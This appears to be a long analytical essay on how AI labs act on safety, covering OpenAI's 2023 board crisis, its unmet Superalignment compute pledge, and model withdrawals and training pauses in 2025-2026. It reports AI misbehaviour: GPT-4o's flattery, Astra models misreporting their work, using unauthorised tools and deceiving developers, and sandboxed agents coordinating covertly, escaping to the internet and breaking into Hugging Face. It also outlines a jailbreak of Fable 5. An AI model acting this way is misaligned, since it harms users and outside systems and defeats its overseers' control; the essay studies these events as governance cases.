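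The two cases show how much a formal commitment to safety constrained OpenAI when executives, staff and investors wanted something else. Neither case began with a dangerous test result, so they are not evidence of how OpenAI responds to one.

### What the board could do on paper

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money, but left the nonprofit in control. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit's board as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The directors' job was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person at most things, benefits all humanity. Most of them were independent directors, who owned no shares.

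Investors had much less formal power. Microsoft had supplied more than 90% of OpenAI's early investment, but it could veto only some transactions and did not control the board. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported this from the spring 2026 trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018 and accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Witnesses at the trial testified under oath to much of what follows.

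A majority of the board could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a meeting. Three directors resigned during 2023, which left six: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independents, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Altman's critics now needed four votes, those of Sutskever and all three independents, instead of the five they would have needed on the earlier board of nine.

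Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In his October 2025 deposition, *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, he confirmed that he had sent a 52-page memo to the independent directors rather than the whole board, which included Altman.

### From dismissal to return

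| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, November 17 | The board dismisses Altman at about noon in San Francisco and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman loses the chairmanship and resigns within hours, as do three senior researchers. |
| Saturday, November 18 | Investors press for Altman's return. The directors reportedly agree in principle to resign, but let a deadline pass. |
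| Sunday, November 19 | Altman and Brockman negotiate at OpenAI's office, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. The board replaces Murati, who wants Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. |
| Monday, November 20 | Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. OpenAI's staff publish a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signs it. |
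| Tuesday, November 21 | The two sides agree that Altman will return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. |
| Wednesday, November 22 | Altman is chief executive again, though without a seat on the board. |

In the end, 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed the letter. They demanded that the board resign and wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Sutskever had told Altman of his dismissal on Friday. By Monday, Sutskever was threatening to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

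Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

The directors never lost their legal authority. Without Altman and Brockman, the board had four members, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote Sutskever three to one after he changed sides. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that the board reversed course when staff began to side with Altman and when Microsoft worked to restore the status quo.

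### Why the directors gave way

Although the board could choose who ran OpenAI, it couldn't stop employees from leaving. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat of mass resignation credible, which such threats usually aren't, because people need salaries and can't all find new jobs at once. The offer also gave Microsoft a way to keep working with the same researchers if OpenAI collapsed, so the directors couldn't count on their largest investor to save the company.

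The share sale also strengthened the threat. Suppose an employee had no strong opinion of Altman but owned shares worth $1 million at the sale price. If most colleagues left, those shares would be worth very little even if the employee stayed. Once most people seemed likely to sign, signing was the safer choice. The 97% figure therefore overstates how many employees thought the board was wrong about Altman.

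Two of the people who helped bring Altman back had serious complaints about him. Sutskever testified that he backtracked to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Murati said at a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026, in Chinese). Toner, however, testified that Murati had waited to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that "she was the wind", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

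Toner has a point, because Murati was running the company that weekend and her open support might have persuaded some staff to wait. But the directors made a serious planning mistake when they appointed her interim chief executive without making sure she would defend their decision.

The directors also explained very little. Employees heard that Altman had not been candid but got no example. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that even Shear, whom the board had just appointed, threatened to resign unless the directors showed evidence of wrongdoing. Sutskever's 52 pages stayed secret. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he told the directors it was "a terrible way to execute it" and that they replied it was too late to stop.

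Better preparation might have changed the outcome. If the board had halted a model over a test result it could publish, it would have had a clearer case to make to staff and would not have had to remove a popular leader. But the employees' shares would still have been at risk.

Hannan and Freeman counted an organisation's form of authority as part of its core. OpenAI's directors changed who held authority within a few minutes, but the change lasted only five days. This fits the prediction that labs don't make core changes that are both quick and lasting. The case fits less well with the Silicon Valley finding that young firms survive a new chief executive more easily than new terms of employment, although the dismissal also threatened OpenAI's terms of employment by putting the share sale at risk.

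### The directors' reasons

In announcing Altman's dismissal, the board wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work. It did not mention a dangerous model, a failed test or a broken safety rule. Some news reports that week linked the dismissal to a research project called Q*, but the directors did not cite it.

Toner gave her first extensive account the following May, when she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, according to Fortune (2024). At the trial she testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors had objected to a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. As one example, she said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

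The safety concerns among these complaints were about procedure. OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board reviewed models before release, but Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before that review took place. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that the model posed no great risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful. TechCrunch called the episode one of the red flags that led to the dismissal.

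Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Sutskever told three directors that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to The Atlantic, as summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*

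The directors found it hard to separate candour from safety because they did not train or test models themselves and could supervise the company only if its executives told them what was happening. McCauley testified that the directors did not trust the information they were getting enough to make informed decisions with it. The FAA had a similar difficulty when it had to learn from Boeing how MCAS worked. Still, no director has described a finding that a particular system was too dangerous to release, so it would be misleading to use the case as an example of a board acting on such a finding.

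Altman denied the central charge, testifying that "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed the dispute on misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He said he came back at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. Musk's lawyer pressed him on his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting its successors with Nadella's approval, California Insider reported.

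The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary, the firm also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, and had done so because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety. Altman then rejoined the board. These findings are compatible with the directors' account, since a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not required to. They are also hard to check, because the firm never produced a written report, as The New Yorker reported in 2026.

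The trial hasn't settled whether Altman was candid with his directors either, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's founding purpose. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The witnesses against Altman had interests of their own, since Sutskever and Murati now run competing companies and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. But Sutskever was still working for Altman when he wrote the memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying".

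### The promise of a fifth

On July 5, 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI had announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The team would focus on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which OpenAI thought might arrive within the decade. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems.

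Every part of the plan needed large amounts of computing power. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever proposed to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on "vast amounts of compute" to do most of the alignment work. Building it would take three steps. First, AI systems would help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, so that the new model had reliable feedback to learn from. Next, automated tools would search the model's behaviour and internal workings for problems. Finally, the team would deliberately train badly behaved models to see whether its methods caught them.

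OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike called this "not a small amount" at the time, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work who said it never had anything close to that amount. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between reassessments, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as flex compute, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

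The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of computing power.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to secure its share of chips. Another source disagreed, saying the problem had existed from the start. Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that the pledge alone did little to guarantee the team chips. Its access depended on Sutskever's standing in the company, which he lost by trying to remove Altman.

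Sutskever formally left in May 2024. Leike announced his resignation on May 17 and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups.

Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on controlling future ones. That is a defensible approach to safety research, but they did not say how much of the promised computing power OpenAI had delivered. The company did not answer Kahn's questions.

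Kahn's sources were anonymous, and most or all of them presumably sympathised with the team. They had reason to hide their names because OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let the company cancel their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known of the provision, called it embarrassing and promised to fix it. The sources agreed on the main point with one another and with Leike, who spoke publicly, and OpenAI has published no figures that contradict them.

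### Why nobody could enforce the pledge

One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of it in the final year.

The difference is large. Let 100 units be one year's use of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and suppose, purely for illustration, that the company's total doubles every year. The percentages show the team's share of that total each year.

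| Year | OpenAI's total | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | Mostly in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 17 (2.1%) |
| Four-year total | 1,500 | 80 | 20 | 20 |

A team that received one unit in its first year would have 5% of what it was due under the first reading of the pledge, but would be exactly on schedule under the last. Nobody could prove a breach until the fourth year ended in July 2027, three years after the team was disbanded.

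OpenAI based the amount on the computing it had secured in 2023, so waiting also reduced the share of its total computing needed to keep the promise. Seventeen units would have taken 17% of the company's computing in the first year, but they take about 2% in the fourth. A company short of chips would naturally put off delivery. The delay hurt the researchers, who were supposed to have solved the problem by the end of year four and could hardly start their large experiments then.

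The wording also left open which teams would receive the computing power. OpenAI pledged it to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and expected many other teams to contribute. A manager could therefore count safety work elsewhere in the company towards the 20%.

The pledge also lacked an owner who had to deliver it and would answer for failing. The executives who rationed chips were also responsible for the company's other research and its products. Altman testified that in 2023 it became clear OpenAI needed much more computing power, both for research and for the models the public was using. Each refusal may have looked reasonable by itself when a small team was asking for more chips and paying customers were waiting. Intel's memory business lost its wafers in much the same way, through a series of decisions at monthly meetings.

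Managers turned down the team's requests for chips while it was still far below its quota. This weakens the otherwise fair argument that 25 people could not have made good use of a fifth of OpenAI's chips in their first year, and that a rigid quota would have wasted some of the chips.

An enforceable pledge would have looked more like a line in a budget. OpenAI could have written a number of chip-hours for Superalignment into each quarterly plan, asked its finance staff to count them, and required the board's consent for any cut. The first shortfall would then have shown up in the autumn of 2023, while Sutskever was still a director. Outsiders would also have needed published figures, because without them they could learn of a shortfall only from people who risked losing their shares by speaking.

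In 2026, Campbell testified that OpenAI had also disbanded her AGI readiness team in 2024 and had become more focused on products over time. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that other teams had taken up some of both groups' research. He did not claim that the 20% computing pledge had survived. Kolter also said that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Staff have much less reason to revolt over a delay than over the dismissal of a chief executive, because a delay is a far smaller demand.

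## Models withdrawn or held back in 2025 and 2026

Withdrawing or holding back one model disrupts a lab less than any other safety change. OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew or held back four models between April 2025 and September 2026. Switching a model off took at most about a day. Noticing the problem was harder, and in one case customers demanded the model back.

### GPT-4o and the flattering update

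In April 2025 GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 24 and 25 OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to reinforcement learning. The company's training software scores each response on several measures, called reward signals, and adds the scores with different weights. OpenAI had introduced a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. It thought this change and several others had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery, though each had looked beneficial alone.

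Some invented numbers illustrate how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer's combined score is 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher when *w* exceeds 0.375. Now suppose *w* starts at 0.2 and two teams each propose a change that adds 0.1. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64, and testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

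OpenAI tested the combined update with automated evaluations, hands-on checks by experts, and a trial that compared a small number of users' reactions with everyone else's. The quantitative results looked good, but none of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable data and launched the update.

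Staff then spent two days watching how people used the model, and by Sunday, April 27, they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults across the service.

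In its first explanation, OpenAI emphasised that one default personality could not suit everybody. In its second, on May 2, it disclosed the testers' doubts and called the launch "the wrong call". It also promised that problems such as deception could block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. Structural inertia theory suggests that a lab will move money and staff before it changes its routines, but OpenAI took only days to promise such a change. Microsoft took more than two years to make its security checks permanent, but it was putting actual rules in place, which is harder than making a promise.

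The rollback probably caused OpenAI little difficulty, since the older version was ready to use. The greater harm was to users who had taken the flattering model's advice for several days, and nobody has measured that harm.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI found it much harder to remove GPT-4o altogether. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and took the older models off ChatGPT's menu to simplify the product, not because it had found a new danger. Many users protested immediately. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend. The next day Altman said paying subscribers could keep the model, and it was back on their menu within about a week.

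OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, more than six months after first trying to. This time it gave two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users it had reported the previous spring would be 500,000 people. Some of them protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

The April rollback was easy because it returned users to the version they had been using the week before, whereas in August they lost a model that had been available for more than a year. Over that time, people learn what a model does well, write instructions that suit it, build software on it and sometimes become attached to it. A lab that is slow to recognise a danger may therefore also find it harder to act on, because more people will rely on the model by then.

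Sycophancy makes this worse because users are likely to want to keep a model trained partly on their approval. The people most at risk may therefore be the ones who object most strongly to its removal. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the dangers of the April update, and a trial that counts users' approval as success can't detect this kind of harm. The company also acknowledged that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

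Users' objections may still be reasonable. Suddenly losing a model they rely on for support can harm them, which is a good argument for giving notice and keeping the old model available for a while. But two weeks' notice is too long if the model is dangerous. The August reversal is also imperfect evidence about safety withdrawals, because OpenAI had only a commercial reason to hold firm. It might have resisted the protests if it could have published a test result showing that GPT-4o was harming people.

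### Claude Mythos Preview

The public can't come to depend on a model that a lab never releases. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The company called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anyone with access could have used it to break into other people's systems.

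Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to a group of organisations, called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in important software first. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among the named partners, and more than 40 other organisations received access. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called the restriction unusual. Anthropic had never published a model card, the document describing a model's abilities and risks, for a model it wasn't selling to the public.

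In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that before a wider release it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would try them first on a less risky model. Willison considered the delay a reasonable trade-off because it gave trusted teams time to prepare.

WaveSpeedAI, an AI vendor, put Anthropic's contribution to the programme at $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since the prices customers pay normally include a margin. The sales Anthropic gave up are unknown.

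Anthropic soon loosened the restriction. It extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and on June 9 it released two versions of a successor model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, which had the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, was released to the public about two months after Anthropic had withheld the first model of this class.

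To make that possible, Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, could not get the computing power it had been promised. One likely reason is that Anthropic couldn't sell Fable 5 until the safeguards were ready, while no OpenAI product launch depended on Superalignment's results.

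### Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, three days after Fable 5 became available, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

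The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that this was a minor failure. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and responses that look dangerous. The company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, so a jailbreak can get past them without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic said the Amazon method got only as far as this "safety margin". When Anthropic tested less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried on the exploit could reproduce it.

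The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduced, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after a 19-day absence.

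This account comes mostly from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in calling the flaw minor. The company said researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. If Anthropic's account is right, the government took a model away from everyone over abilities that people could get elsewhere. The timing is less open to dispute, and it indicates that a lab can switch off its newest model worldwide within hours, though customers had had only three days to come to rely on this one.

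The directive worked much like the FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX, but only by accident. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, Americans could have kept using a model that the government considered unsafe in foreign hands. Export controls restrict who may use a product, so they are poorly suited to dealing with a flaw in the product.

The government and Anthropic also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and so no clear test for when Fable 5 could return. Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on the first measure. The scale would let officials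 say which score worried them and what would have to change, though it wouldn't end such disagreements.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at completing difficult tasks without human help. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

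Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on deception, because it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. She said it had also done worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization, because it would proceed without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

The second fault was closely related to the improvement OpenAI wanted. An agent that stops at every obstacle is of little use, but one that always finds a way past may do things nobody allowed. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that Jain described the problem as finding the right line between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness". GPT-4o's flattery had a similar origin, since OpenAI had rewarded the model for pleasing users and it learned to do so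 too much. OpenAI could not remove either fault and leave everything else unchanged.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because of its researchers' concerns fits its promise after the GPT-4o rollback that deception could block a launch. In 2025 it had released a model despite its testers' doubts. The evidence was stronger in 2026, since Astra had done badly on formal alignment tests, so the decision doesn't prove that OpenAI would now act on a tester's impression alone.

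Zeff described the release of GPT-6.1 Astra as scrapped, while an Associated Press story in Japan Today, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it delayed. Both descriptions are fair, because the model never came out, but OpenAI said it would build future versions on the same base model, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, produces the base model, so OpenAI lost only some of the work done after that stage. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

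Customers therefore waited roughly two to six weeks longer for a new flagship than OpenAI had planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared. The announcement also came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI did have a cheaper model from the same generation to offer them, which Wheatley (2026) reported on in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* the day after OpenAI shelved Astra.

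Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but objected to a private company making it. A rival under more commercial pressure might have released the same model. Letting governments decide also has risks, as in the Fable 5 case, where officials stopped a model without telling its developer exactly what was wrong. Jackson proposed a regulatory framework in which governments assess models before release, which would at least require them to run tests before deciding.

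### How quickly each model stopped

| Case | Who decided | Recognition and decision | Execution | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | About 3 days after the full rollout | About 24 hours | The update did not return |
| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | OpenAI | Not a safety decision | Immediate | About a week |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Not public | None needed | About 2 months, through Fable 5 |
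| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US government | Up to 3 days after launch | Hours | 19 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Not public | None needed | About 7 weeks, through GPT-6.2 Astra |

These times support the prediction that labs can make peripheral changes within days. But outsiders can measure how fast a lab recognised a problem only when the model was already public. For the two models held back before release, outsiders don't know when the first bad result appeared or how long people argued about it. The GPT-4o figure also leaves out the testers' doubts before launch, so the true recognition time was longer.

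The restart times have a different weakness, because Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra came back only as successors, and a successor's release doesn't prove that the lab has fixed the original fault. For Fable 5, Anthropic at least published how often its new classifier blocked the reported technique.

### What continues after a lab holds back a release

Withholding a model from release does not stop people inside the company from using it. The June directive had to cover Anthropic's foreign employees because they could use the same models internally. Anthropic's broader halt to general releases in the autumn of 2026 did not restrict internal use.

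Internal use can harm outsiders too. Kobie reported that by late September 2026 OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, in addition to an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Jackson blamed many such incidents on OpenAI's repeated failure to secure its models internally. Shelving a public release does not prevent them, because the agent is already running on the developer's own computers.

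Labs therefore need a separate check before their own staff can use a model. OpenAI said it had introduced one for GPT-6 Astra, an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, along with stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain said the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). It is unclear whether staff could still use the model after it was shelved.

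A lab can also cancel a release without pausing training. OpenAI did pause training of its most advanced models a week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but that was a separate step, and an earlier pause had interrupted some GPT-6 Astra work that summer. A lab can hold back one model while it trains a more capable one from the same base. That may be the best way to correct the fault, but the next model can then arrive before anyone understands what went wrong with the last.

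The older model, GPT-6 Astra, also stays in public use. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. The model often appeared to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but according to Jackson it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI had judged GPT-6.1 Astra partly by comparing it with this model. Such a comparison can stop a lab from releasing a less safe model, but the lab still has to decide whether the model it already sells is safe enough.

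## OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 because of what AI agents did during the company's training and tests. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. In the summer, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, it stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days after an agent reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be offline.

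Staff began stopping the dangerous runs within hours of the alerts that led to the two pauses. But the summer alert came 54 days after employees first saw agents getting around their restrictions.

### Eight weeks of missed signs

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. In May and June 2026, it was training several research models that it did not plan to release, and it intended many of their agents to work alone and offline.

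On May 12 an agent left a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, which turned the service into a message board. By May 26 some agents were also reaching the internet without permission. The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes what its staff noticed and how they responded:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
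|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents go on doing both |
| June 27 | A security tool flags unusual network activity, and responders trace it to a test called ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the shared service | Staff rebuild the service, and tests resume on July 7 |
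| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping ExploitGym within six hours |
| July 20 | Staff connect the activity to a break-in at Hugging Face | They tell Hugging Face and block ExploitGym completely |

On June 27, the responders saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or why it mattered. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem, closed the flaw they had found, and let the tests resume after two days. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again by another route.

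ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and some of its tasks may be impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents rarely gave up on these tasks and tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Earlier training had made this worse by sometimes rewarding agents for cheating or tampering with their surroundings.

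Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own programs on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied private code and data. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI's alert on July 19 came from agents attacking its internal systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems, so the two companies would probably have made the connection eventually, but perhaps much later.

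OpenAI has acknowledged that it missed chances to act. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have". The blog post's wording is more accurate, because on June 27 the responders had already traced the problem to one test, and stopping that test would have been a small loss for OpenAI compared with what followed.

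### What stopped in the summer, and what didn't

The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. By the next day, the company had blocked anyone from starting the test again.

OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The model behind most of the attack was harder to shut down. Staff reported on July 23 that they had stopped all work involving its family of models, and on July 25 OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On July 29 staff found and shut down one more little-used version. So it took OpenAI ten days to be sure that a model used by only a small number of employees was off. This supports the prediction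 that execution time depends more on how many places a model is used in than on how hard it is to switch off.

The training pause was a separate and broader step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI has said the pause began in late July, so it ended between about August 4 and August 14. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the pause affected training for Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, and for later versions.

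Much of OpenAI's work continued. The company announced no halt to pretraining, and customers could still use its released models. Some research resumed fairly quickly, after staff built a more limited and secure way for models to run code. They then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could restart.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was still on hold on August 26. Meanwhile, staff used smaller runs to check how models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. Fortune (2026) also reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing. Because the largest run had not started, delaying it left no half-trained model to store and no engineers waiting to resume training.

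### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

Meanwhile, OpenAI found a different reason to slow down. On the night of August 6, it concluded from several days of tests that Astra might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

OpenAI calls this policy the Preparedness Framework and first published it in December 2023. The framework rates dangerous abilities, and earlier models had reached no higher than "High" for cybersecurity. A model is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out:

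- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, when someone gives it only a broad goal.

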